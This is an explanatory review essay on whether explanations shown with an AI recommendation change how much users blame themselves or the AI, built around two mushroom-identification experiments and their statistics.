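# Does explaining an AI's decision change how people judge their own responsibility for acting on it?

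## What explanations and blame are, and how one might change the other

Software that recommends an action often gives a reason. For example, a navigation app directs a driver to turn right into a side street and shows the message "main road closed for works". The app is using last week's data. The roadworks have finished and the main road is open again. The side street, which was two-way during the works, is back to one-way, and a parked van hides the no-entry sign. The driver turns right and knocks down a cyclist coming the other way.

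If the app had shown only an arrow, the driver could tell herself afterwards that she had nothing to go on. But it also gave a reason, and she could see traffic moving on the main road through the windscreen. She may come to see the message as a warning that she missed, or as a sign that the app had accounted for the road conditions and that the decision was really the app's. The question is whether an explanation shown with an AI recommendation makes someone who follows it feel more or less responsible when harm results, or makes no difference.

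### Explanations

Explainable AI refers to methods that show a user why an AI system gave a particular output. Many produce post-hoc explanations, which come after the output and usually only approximate how the model reached it. For example, an image classifier can mark the regions of a photograph that most influenced its answer, or display similar pictures from its training data. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues used both techniques in an app for identifying mushrooms. They call such explanations "recommend and defend", a term from the computer scientist Tim Miller, because the system gives one answer and reasons for it without explaining why it ruled out the others.

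The message in the navigation app is of this sort. It is also incoherent. An explanation is incoherent if it visibly doesn't fit the recommendation or the case, or if it contradicts itself, and any of these is a sign of a possible error. "Main road closed" doesn't fit the case when it is displayed to someone looking at an open main road. Some wrong recommendations come without such a sign, because an app can give a bad instruction and a plausible reason for it.

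### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

"Responsible" has several meanings, and the experiments do not all ask about the same one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) separates the duties that come with a role from causal, moral and legal responsibility. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The driver turned the wheel, the app gave the instruction, and whoever parked the van also contributed. Moral responsibility concerns whether it is fair to blame the driver for the accident. For that, philosophers usually require that she knew, or could have known, what mattered about her act (the epistemic condition).

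The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Blame* (2014) describes blame as a particular way of responding to something of negative normative significance about someone or their behaviour, and the response can be a belief, an emotion or a rebuke. Self-blame is the blame that a person assigns to herself. Legal liability is for a court to find, so a participant's rating on a questionnaire does not establish it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) notes that liability requires, among other things, that the defendant be a "but-for" cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without her.

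These distinctions show up in people's answers. Carro and Lagnado had participants read about a user who orders an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which the system then does. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the user 82 and the AI 62 for causing the losses. The gap was about twice as wide for blame, at 87 against 47. Yet their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the user did not differ significantly from their estimates without the AI. Asking only one of these questions would therefore have given a different picture of who was responsible.

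How responsible people say someone is can also differ from how much they punish that person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants rated a selfish decision-maker as slightly less responsible when the advice to be selfish came from a human rather than an AI, but they did not punish the decision-maker any less. People's sense of their own responsibility may also not match their real contribution. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares people's own ratings with a measure computed from their behaviour, the average share of the outcome that only the human contributed. Nearly all the evidence on explanations concerns how responsible people feel.

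### The Path Model of Blame

The mushroom studies rely on the account in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) of how people get from a bad event to a judgement of blame. Malle and his colleagues leave the term "responsibility" out of their theory, calling it "hopelessly equivocal" because researchers have used it for causality, obligation, intention and blame itself. A man who breaks a norm on purpose but for a good reason is responsible for what he did, in the ordinary sense of the word, but does not deserve blame.

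In Malle and colleagues' Path Model of Blame, a person first detects an event that violates a norm, then considers whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, she may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If one did, she judges whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, she considers the agent's reasons, which may justify it or make it worse. For an unintentional one, she considers whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have (capacity). She blames the agent only if she finds or assumes both. Malle and colleagues allow that all of this can happen quickly and without conscious thought, and that people skip steps when they already have the information.

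The model's early steps are easy to apply to the accident. The cyclist is hurt, the driver's turn helped to cause it, and she turned on purpose but did not mean to hit anyone. Her obligation is also clear. Malle and colleagues use almost the same case, a pedestrian killed in traffic, to show that people often know about an obligation from the event alone, because everyone takes drivers to have a duty to prevent such accidents. The remaining step is capacity, which has a physical and a cognitive part. She was physically able to drive straight on. If the sign was hidden and the screen showed only an arrow, she could hardly have foreseen the danger. If the screen said "main road closed" but the road ahead was open, she could have noticed that the two didn't match. An explanation can therefore affect the cognitive part of capacity. It may also affect obligation, since Malle and colleagues note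 that knowing about a risk can create a duty to take special care.

There is decent evidence that capacity matters. Malle and colleagues review a study in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident after the researchers drew attention to the precaution of putting on a seat belt. They also cite work on victims of severe accidents, who often blame themselves because they believe they could have prevented what happened. They concede that there is less direct evidence on obligation, because most studies use stories in which the agent obviously had an obligation.

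In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, Spellman objects that blame may be part of a repeating, two-way process in which thoughts about what might have been affect blame and blame affects those thoughts. If so, a driver might first feel guilty and only then decide that she could have noticed. A second objection comes from *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, by Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022). Their participants recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid a crash, but still blamed primarily the driver. Perhaps they thought that a driver's duty outweighs her diminished capacity. Whatever their reason, a change in what people think someone could have done need not bring a matching change in blame.

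### From explanation to self-blame

Mara and colleagues combine the Path Model with explainable AI. An incoherent explanation may reveal that the system is unreliable. A user who later learns of the harm may then conclude that she could have recognised the error. If capacity matters as described in the Path Model, she should blame herself more. The explanation would therefore affect self-blame through her perceived ability to notice the error. She forms this belief afterwards, and can hold it whether or not she would have caught the error at the time.

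Their argument also involves scapegoating, which means blaming another target to reduce one's own guilt. An AI system is a convenient scapegoat as long as its user can claim to have had no way of checking it. An explanation with a visible fault removes that excuse. On this reasoning, users who see such an explanation should blame the AI less and themselves more, so a study that finds only less blame of the AI confirms half of the prediction.

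An explanation may not make the driver blame herself more, for several reasons. She may never read it. She may read it and notice nothing odd, or a sensible reason may accompany a bad instruction. She could then fairly say that she checked what she could, and she might blame herself less than if she had seen only an arrow. She may also accept that she could have noticed the error but still think the app was responsible for choosing the right road. An experiment that shows explanations to only one of two groups and then asks both about blame can test whether explanations change blame, but not how. To learn how, a researcher has to measure whether people believe they could have noticed the error, and preferably also vary the quality of the explanation.

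### The opposite route

An explanation could also make the AI look like a competent decision-maker, so that people assign more responsibility to it and less to the user. Mara and colleagues raise this possibility because the Path Model implies that people will blame a system more if it appears more capable of preventing harm.

The first half of this route has some support. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports from earlier work that users given long written explanations tend to believe plausible-sounding ones without checking closely whether they are accurate or coherent. It also reports that explanations supporting an AI's prediction lead users to over-rely on it, following recommendations that are wrong. The content of an explanation may hardly matter, since *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) refers to "placebic" explanations, which raise trust merely by being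 present. In the nurse study itself, participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but their acceptance of the recommendations and their confidence did not change significantly. Even if explanations do make users trust an app more, that does not mean users have handed it the responsibility.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) set out two rival predictions about how people judge a driver who has an AI warning assistant. If people see the assistant as a contributor, they should assign it some of the responsibility and the driver less. If they see it as a mere tool that informs her, they should hold her as responsible as before, or more so because she knew more. When a crash occurred, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible with the assistant active than with it inactive, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the assistant 47 points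 more responsible, even though they described it as a tool. The assistant gave warnings without reasons, so the result shows that responsibility can shift to an advisory AI, but it doesn't show that an explanation would shift it.

A person can blame both herself and the app severely, so more blame for one need not mean less for the other. Meier, Wylie and Laham did find that trade-off in *Who's to Blame?*, whether the agent blamed more was human or machine. The two routes might also operate in the same group of users and cancel out, leaving the average unchanged despite both effects.

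### Who is judging

In some experiments, people carry out a task with an AI system and then rate their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone and reported how responsible they felt after a crash in the last round. In other experiments, participants only imagine being the user in a vignette, a short invented story that they read and judge. In a third kind, participants are outsiders who read about somebody else's accident, as in the study by Longin and colleagues. The mushroom studies fall between the first two kinds, because participants actually sorted pictures with an app but only imagined the poisoning.

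Responsibility ratings differ depending on whether people judge themselves or someone else. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told some participants that they worked with an AI system in a bank, and told others that an employee called Jo did. After a discriminatory lending mistake, participants judging Jo assigned her 64 out of 100 points for responsibility, while those judging themselves assigned 56. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied the same contrast in a laboratory by pairing someone who used a system with an observer. Outsiders have no guilt to relieve, so their ratings can provide little evidence about scapegoating. They may also judge carelessly. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the Path Model, holds that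 standards of evidence for blame decline when the critic is anonymous or the interaction is online, and many of these studies recruit anonymous participants online.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the studies use rating scales, often from 1 ("no blame at all") to 7 ("the greatest possible amount of blame"). The points have no fixed unit, so a 5 means little until it is compared with another group's answers to the same question. When each party has a separate scale, a participant can give both the AI and herself a 7. But Nyilasy and colleagues used a slider that divides 100 points between two parties, so giving one party more points leaves fewer for the other.

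The effect size *d* expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If self-blame averages 5.0 with explanations and 4.5 without, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 0.33. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

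A correlation *r* describes how closely two ratings go together across people, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one rating that goes along with the other, which is 4% for an *r* of 0.2. A correlation doesn't show which way any influence runs. If people who think they could have noticed the error also blame themselves more, they may blame themselves because of that belief, or they may have started looking for signs they missed because they already blamed themselves.

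## The first mushroom experiment: less blame for the AI, no more self-blame

Mara and colleagues ran their first experiment online with 410 people, whose average age was about 45. Participants imagined going into a forest to collect mushrooms for a meal. For each of 15 photographs, they judged whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. Forestly, an app invented for the study, gave them recommendations. These came from a real image classifier, and some were wrong.

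The team's web article, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* (XAI means explainable AI), explains why the team chose mushrooms. Many edible species have poisonous lookalikes, and the visible differences can be tiny. The parasol mushroom is edible, but its lookalike, the death cap, can kill someone who eats about 30 grams. The team used only species with known lookalikes, so a mistake by the app was both believable and serious.

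Of the 410 participants, 208 saw the app's classification alone and 202 also saw explanations. Both groups saw a ranked list of likely species, each with a percentage and a note on whether it is edible, along with an overall edibility score. The percentage for the top species varied between 40% and 100%, so a low figure gave participants in either group a reason to doubt the app's best guess.

The comparison of blame ignores a second treatment in the experiment. According to the web article, half of the people in each group read a short introduction to how the AI worked. The introduction had no significant effect on how well people sorted the mushrooms. Because the same share of each group read it, it is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

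### Heat maps and similar pictures

The explanations combined two techniques. One of them, Grad-CAM, produces a heat map, a coloured overlay on the photograph that marks the regions that counted most towards the classifier's answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks, which process an image through a series of layers. The last convolutional layer produces a set of small grids, called feature maps, which each show how strongly a pattern the network has learned, such as part of an object, appears at each position in the picture.

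Grad-CAM first works out how much the score for the chosen species would change if the values in a feature map rose slightly. The average of these changes over all positions is the weight of that map. The heat at each position is then the weighted sum of the maps, with negative totals set to zero:

heat = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

Here *A*₁ is the value of the first feature map at that position and *w*₁ is the map's weight. Suppose the app answers "parasol mushroom". One map responds to scaly caps and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to dead leaves and has a weight of −0.2. At a position where the maps have values of 0.8 and 0.5, the heat is (0.5 × 0.8) − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3, and the overlay marks it. At a position with only leaves, the sum is negative and the overlay stays blank. If the leaves had a large positive weight, the overlay would mark the forest floor instead, and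 a user could see that the app had based its answer on something other than the mushroom.

The heat map is coarse. In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had only 14 by 14 cells, stretched over the whole photograph. It also shows where the network found evidence, but not what that evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a map can highlight a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". Heat over a mushroom's cap could reflect its colour, texture or shape. Because the method discards negative totals, the map also leaves out regions that counted against the answer, which someone looking for a mistake would especially want to see.

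The other technique shows the user training pictures that resemble the new photograph. Mara and colleagues adapted the software provided in *ExMatchina*, by Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues. The software runs the photograph through the network, records the activity in one of the late layers, and retrieves the training pictures that produced the most similar activity. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) compares this kind of explanation to a doctor citing earlier cases to support a treatment. Because similarity is measured by the network's activity, the retrieved pictures can look quite different from the photograph to a person. If the photograph shows a mushroom with a smooth cap and all the retrieved examples have scaly caps, the user can see a reason to doubt the answer.

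People seem to find examples easier to use than heat maps. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020), online workers compared explanation methods and preferred examples for every type of data except text sentiment. The mushroom team later showed the same combined explanations to visitors at an arts festival, and most of those who commented said they had looked mainly at the similar pictures. Their comments were informal, but they suggest that the pictures may have produced most of the explanations' effect in the online experiment. The experiment can't separate the effects of the pictures and the heat maps, because the same participants saw both.

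### The poisoned friend

After the sorting task, all participants read the same vignette. It told them to assume that they had taken a mushroom on the AI's recommendation and given it to a friend to eat. The mushroom was poisonous, and the friend suffered nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea. Participants then rated how much blame the AI deserved and how much they themselves deserved, on separate seven-point scales.

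The two accounts of the project differ on when the team asked these questions. The web article mentions them only for the festival and the later online study. The journal article, published afterwards, reports them for the first online experiment. Its sample of 410 matches that experiment and not the festival, where the team had usable data from 328 people.

| Rating | Without explanations | With explanations | Effect of explanations (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
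|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame on the AI | 4.15 | 3.72 | 0.25 lower | 0.05 to 0.44 lower | .012 |
| Self-blame | 5.34 | 5.53 | 0.14 higher | 0.05 lower to 0.34 higher | .15 |

The *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below .05. The drop in blame on the AI was significant, and would remain so at a stricter threshold of .025 to allow for the two comparisons. The drop was small, at 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. Self-blame was 0.19 points higher with explanations, but this difference was not significant.

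Both groups blamed themselves more than they blamed the AI, by 1.19 points without explanations and 1.81 with them. One reason may be that, in the vignette, participants in both groups could have left the mushroom in the forest. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if they know the person could have taken control, even if only in theory. An explanation could only add the more specific thought that participants could have noticed the app's mistake.

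High self-blame also limits how far it can rise. An average of 5.34 is less than two points from the top of the scale, and anyone who gave themselves a 7 could not go higher. The ratings were also less spread out with explanations, with a standard deviation of 1.19 against 1.50. Perhaps fewer people in that group gave themselves low blame ratings. The averages and standard deviations alone can't confirm this, because fewer very high ratings would also narrow the spread.

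### What the self-blame result can exclude

We can't conclude from this result that explanations have no effect on self-blame. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise this kind of inference in medicine. In one of their examples, investigators called removing the adenoids ineffective against middle-ear infections, although their trial's confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

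How large an effect could the mushroom experiment have missed? The textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification* recommends calculating a study's power for a range of possible effects. Power is the probability of getting a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. It depends on the standard error of *d*, which measures how much *d* would vary by chance from one such experiment to the next. With groups of 208 and 202, this is approximately:

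√(1/208 + 1/202) ≈ 0.099

An observed *d* has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, which is 0.19 here. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, so that only one experiment in five misses the threshold by chance. The true effect therefore has to be 2.8 × 0.099, or about 0.28.

Power falls quickly for smaller effects. An experiment of this size has about a 53% chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.2, the conventional "small" effect, and a 29% chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.14. The researchers would have needed around 800 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.14 with 80% power. They had chosen their sample size with a power analysis, but for an experiment designed to study trust and decisions.

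The confidence interval also gives little reason to think that explanations affect blame on the AI more strongly than self-blame. The interval contains the effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, and for self-blame it runs from a decrease of 0.05 to an increase of 0.34, or from a decrease of about 0.07 points on the scale to an increase of about 0.45. Blame on the AI fell by 0.25, or 0.43 points. A rise of that size in self-blame is within the interval, though only just when measured in points.

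The interval, however, is compatible with a modest rise in self-blame but almost no fall. This counts against the idea that explanations make the AI look like the real decision-maker and so relieve users of blame. If that were the main effect here, the group with explanations should have blamed the AI more and themselves less. Instead, they blamed the AI less, and their average self-blame was, if anything, slightly higher.

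### Is the AI harder to use as a scapegoat?

Mara and colleagues suggest that explanations made it harder for participants to shift blame onto the AI, because the explanations showed irregularities in the app's reasoning. Participants who had seen them could less easily claim that they had no way of checking the app's answers.

Some evidence supports the premise that people use AI in this way. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for those of others. We would expect this bias if blaming an AI helps people excuse themselves, but it doesn't show that an explanation takes the excuse away.

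If participants without explanations had been using the AI as a scapegoat, they should have blamed themselves less than the other group did. They did, but the difference was too small to be significant, and Mara and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suggest either group shifted more blame away from themselves. Their account could be defended on the grounds that the scales were separate, so participants could blame the AI more without blaming themselves less. But scapegoating is supposed to reduce guilt. If it can leave self-blame unchanged, detecting it would require some other measure of guilt, and the researchers report none for this experiment.

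The researchers also did not ask participants whether they could have noticed the error, so the experiment did not measure the step between an incoherent explanation and self-blame. Participants with explanations may have been more convinced than the others that they could have noticed it, or they may have been no more convinced. The second is a real possibility because both versions of the app included percentages.

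Participants also had no incoherent explanation to judge for the mushroom that poisoned the friend, because the vignette included no explanation, photograph, species or percentage. When the groups rated blame, the only difference between them was that one had just seen explanations for 15 other mushrooms. To feel that she had missed a warning, a participant would have had to imagine an explanation for the poisonous mushroom and then imagine a fault in it. She could just as easily have imagined a convincing explanation. The team later gave a good example of a worrying explanation, a heat map that highlights only odd patches of the background. Including a heat map like that in the vignette for half of the participants, and a sensible one for the rest, would have tested directly whether an incoherent explanation raises self-blame.

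Mara and colleagues suggest counterfactual explanations as another way to make errors easier to spot. Their app gave reasons only for its own answer. With counterfactual explanations, users could also ask why it had ruled out the alternatives, for example why a mushroom is a parasol and not a death cap. The researchers expect this to give users more control and more responsibility for the outcome. They also think users might blame an app more if it seems to be defending its decisions instead of being open about them. The explanations in this experiment only justified the app's answers, but people who saw them blamed the AI less, so any such increase in blame was either absent or too weak to show.

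Scapegoating is not the only possible explanation for the drop in blame on the AI. Mara and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the AI as an actor with a mind of its own. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises experiments in which people blamed an AI more when they thought its mind was more human-like. If heat maps and retrieved pictures made Forestly look more mechanical, participants would have had less reason to blame it. The first mushroom experiment did not measure this either. More simply, participants with explanations may have felt goodwill towards a useful app, since they had also sorted the mushrooms more accurately. Or the explanations may have made the app seem like a source of evidence, with the decision left to the user. Any of these could reduce blame on the AI without a matching rise in self-blame. The drop may also have been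 a chance result, since the team's second experiment, with 501 people, did not reproduce it.

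## The second mushroom experiment: self-blame and the belief that one could have noticed

In their second experiment, Mara and colleagues asked participants whether they could have recognised the app's mistake, which they had not asked in the first. The 501 participants, whose average age was about 46, played an online game in which they hunted for mushrooms with Forestly, judging ten mushrooms instead of 15. A control group saw only the app's classifications. Three other groups also saw explanations, but each group saw only one type: Grad-CAM heat maps, similar pictures from the training data, or a new technique based on network dissection. This let the team compare heat maps with similar pictures, which the first experiment had combined.

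### Heat maps with labels

The team built the new technique because visitors to the arts festival had found heat maps hard to use. According to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, they wanted a map that also linked the marked regions to concepts people associate with mushrooms.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, describe a way to find out which parts of an image network respond to things that people have words for. They start with a large collection of pictures in which people have labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly by outlining them. They run the pictures through the network and examine one unit at a time, a unit being the part of a layer that produces one feature map. For each unit, they mark the regions where its activity is in the top 0.5%. They then compare these regions with the labelled regions for each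 concept:

overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 1,000 squares across the whole collection, the regions labelled "stem" cover 800, and 150 squares are in both. Together they cover 1,000 + 800 − 150 = 1,650 squares, so the score is 150/1,650, or about 0.09. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, and they label the unit with its highest-scoring concept.

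Forestly's version highlighted where the classifier's most important detectors were most active and labelled each with the concept it had learned to detect. A plain heat map might show that the stem contributed to the answer. A label could also show that the app had detected a ring on the stem, which would give a user who saw no ring a reason to doubt the recommendation.

But the label itself may be wrong. A score just above 0.04 means that the unit's regions and the concept's regions mostly don't overlap. A unit that responds to something missing from the labelled collection won't get a good label. Bau and colleagues asked online workers to check labels for units that people could interpret. For the highest layer tested, the workers accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of those written by people. An odd label may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong even though the recommendation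 is fine.

### A friend who knows mushrooms

The new vignette asked participants to imagine a real mushroom hunt with "the 'Forestly' app from this study". In it, they picked a mushroom that the app classified as edible and gave it to a friend they knew was very into mushrooms. That evening, the friend fell ill with the same symptoms as in the first experiment. Naming the app gave participants a reason to imagine the version they had just used, including its explanations, but the vignette again described no explanation for the poisonous mushroom.

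Participants rated how much they blamed the AI, its developers, themselves and the friend on separate seven-point scales. They then rated, on five-point scales, whether they could have recognised that the classification was wrong and how severe the consequences were. They also answered questions about the AI, such as whether it had a mind of its own.

Participants blamed themselves less than in the first experiment (4.74 on average, compared with 5.34 and 5.53 in the two earlier groups) and blamed the AI more (4.63, compared with 4.15 and 3.72). Their ratings of themselves and the AI no longer differed significantly. Average blame was 4.27 for the developers and 3.70 for the friend.

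A friend who knows mushrooms might have spotted the mistake, which could explain why participants blamed themselves less. One participant wrote that the friend "should have checked what he eats". But participants who blamed the friend more did not blame themselves less (*r* = −.01). The team had also added the game and two more targets of blame, so it isn't clear which change reduced self-blame.

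### Blame with and without explanations

| Group | Blame on the AI | Self-blame | Difference in self-blame from control (*d*) | *p*, uncorrected | *p*, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.72 | 4.61 | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 4.53 | 4.71 | 0.07 | .29 | .90 |
| Similar pictures | 4.62 | 4.95 | 0.25 | .02 | .15 |
| Network dissection | 4.60 | 4.74 | 0.10 | .22 | .81 |

Blame on the AI was slightly lower in all three explanation groups than in the control group, but none of the differences was significant. For self-blame, only the group with similar pictures differed noticeably, scoring 0.34 points above the control group. This difference was significant before correction (*p* = .02) but not after (*p* = .15).

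Mara and colleagues needed the correction because they made three comparisons. If explanations have no effect, a single comparison has a 5% chance of producing a *p*-value below .05. With three independent comparisons, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The chance is a little lower here because all three comparisons used the same control group. The researchers used Dunnett's test, which keeps the overall chance at 5% by requiring a larger difference in each comparison.

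The uncorrected value of .02 is also one-sided, meaning it counts only chance differences in the direction of more self-blame. The two-sided value, the kind reported for the first experiment, is about .047, so the result was borderline even before the correction.

One could object that the correction is too strict, because there were reasons to expect the most from similar pictures. Festival visitors had relied on them, and Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, found that, among the same 501 people, these pictures improved decisions most. But Mara and colleagues did not single out that comparison, and they call for larger studies of example-based explanations to settle the matter.

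The second experiment had more participants than the first, but they were split into four groups of only about 125 each. This raised the standard error of *d* for each comparison to about 0.126, from 0.099 in the first experiment. If explanations reduce blame on the AI by a *d* of 0.25, as the first experiment suggested, each comparison had only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, and less after the correction. The failure to reproduce the first result is therefore weak evidence that it was a fluke.

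A rough calculation that combines the three explanation groups gives a more precise estimate. If the groups were equal in size, their average self-blame was 4.80, which is 0.19 points above the control group, the same difference as in the first experiment. Averaging the two experiments, weighted by their precision, gives a *d* of about 0.14 for self-blame, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.28. For blame on the AI, the same calculation gives a drop of 0.17, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.31. The experiments used different explanations and vignettes, and nobody planned this analysis in advance, so it can't establish either effect, but it suggests that a small rise in self-blame is more likely than a fall.

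### Did participants use the AI as a scapegoat?

How much participants blamed the AI was almost uncorrelated with how much they blamed themselves (r = .01). If they were scapegoating the AI, the correlation should have been negative. With 501 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.08 to .10, so anything more than a slight trade-off is unlikely.

Perceived severity doesn't seem to be hiding a trade-off between blaming the AI and blaming oneself. Participants who considered the poisoning more severe blamed both the AI (*r* = .16) and themselves (*r* = .25) more, which could mask a trade-off, but the correlation between the two ratings is still close to zero after controlling for severity (about −.03). Participants don't seem to have shifted blame from themselves to the developers either. Blame on the developers correlated strongly with blame on the AI (*r* = .63) but not with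 self-blame (*r* = .01).

In written explanations of their ratings, only a few participants portrayed themselves as victims of someone else's action, like the person who wrote that the AI "told me to pick the mushroom". Some blamed everyone who had contributed about equally, and others called the poisoning an accident for which nobody was to blame. The correlation could be near zero even if a few participants scapegoated the AI, because many others didn't reason that way. Everyone in the mushroom experiment judged their own mistake, so a better test would compare how people judge the AI after their own mistake and after someone else's, as Dong and Bocian did.

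The ratings give little reason to think that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more, since the direct correlation between the two was only .01. Most participants did not think the AI had a mind or free will, giving it an average of 1.99 out of 5 for having a mind of its own and 1.80 for having free will. Participants who held the AI responsible for its actions tended to blame it more (*r* = .30) and to attribute more of a mind to it (*r* = .37), and Mara and colleagues conclude that mind attribution is indirectly associated with blame.

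### Perceived ability to notice the error

Participants who thought they could have recognised the wrong classification did blame themselves more, as the Path Model predicts. The correlation was .17, so differences in perceived ability went along with about 3% of the variation in self-blame. The standard deviations, 1.43 for self-blame and 0.98 for perceived ability, convert the correlation into points on the scales:

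0.17 × 1.43 / 0.98 ≈ 0.25

Each step up the five-point ability scale was therefore associated with about a quarter of a point more self-blame on the seven-point scale, or only about one point from the lowest answer to the highest. The real link may be stronger, because the team measured each judgement with a single question, and careless or uncertain answers weaken a correlation.

Perceived severity correlated more strongly with self-blame (*r* = .25, about 6% of the variation), although the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. All participants read about the same symptoms, so the differences in severity were only in how bad they thought the poisoning was.

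The averages may be more informative than the correlation. Participants' ratings of their ability to notice the app's mistake averaged 2.67, below the midpoint of that scale, while their self-blame ratings averaged 4.74, above the midpoint of theirs. If the relationship is linear, participants who gave the lowest possible ability rating would still rate their self-blame at about 4.3 on average. Participants evidently blamed themselves for something besides failing to notice the mistake.

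In their comments, most of the reasons people gave concerned someone's obligation or capacity to prevent the poisoning. One person who blamed themselves wrote that they could have had an expert evaluate the mushroom. This would have prevented the harm even if nothing on the screen looked wrong. In the Path Model, capacity covers any way of preventing the event, but the five-point question covered only recognising the misclassification. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that capacity in general matters little to self-blame. None of the comments that Mara and colleagues quote mentions an explanation.

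The evidence on obligation comes only from these comments, because participants did not rate their own obligation on a scale. People may also give reasons that justify a rating they reached in some other way.

### Which comes first, the belief or the blame?

Mara and colleagues write in their abstract that blame "depends on" perceived obligation and capacity, but in the discussion they stress that their data are correlational and that the causal order comes from the Path Model. The order of the questions is also a problem, because participants rated blame before they rated their ability to notice the error. Someone who had just rated their own blame at 6 might have adjusted the next answer to match.

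Knowing the outcome can also distort the belief that one could have noticed. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students read short descriptions of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. Some students learned no outcome, and the others read that one of the four had happened. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description. Students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. The difference appeared in all 24 comparisons and averaged 10.8 percentage points.

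The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. The description said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, an odd patch on a heat map might seem like an obvious warning only after the friend has been poisoned.

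In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They overestimated what they would have known. Participants in the mushroom experiment had a similar task, since they knew about the poisoning when they judged whether they could have recognised the mistake. Roese and Vohs (2012) note that hindsight bias has important consequences in negligence and medical malpractice law.

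The evidence for the original finding is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication (890 people, average *d* of 0.60) and two failed ones. Hindsight bias also takes several forms. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes the impression that an event was bound to happen from the impression that one could have foreseen it, and notes that either can occur without the other. The belief that one could have noticed an error is closer to the second.

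Hindsight bias doesn't require guilt. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* describes people who feel guilty because they overestimate what they could have predicted and controlled. Their belief is exaggerated, but it still causes the guilt, as in the Path Model. Because every participant knew about the poisoning, hindsight could also have raised everyone's perceived ability without producing any correlation with self-blame. For guilt to cause the belief instead, people who already felt guilty would have to search harder for signs they had missed, or read more into them.

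To avoid blame, people may also deny that they could have foreseen a bad outcome. Mark, Boburka and colleagues (2003), in *I couldn't have seen it coming*, predicted that people affected by a bad outcome would judge it less foreseeable than others do. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* reports that this happened with failed stock purchases, but that other researchers have found conflicting results. Blank and Peters, in *Controllability and hindsight components*, consider the explanation that people who had control over an event play down its foreseeability, and with it their own blame. The mushroom participants had control because they chose to pick the mushroom and give it away. If some of them avoided blame by denying that they could have noticed, participants who rated their ability to notice lower would also blame themselves less, and the correlation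 would again be positive.

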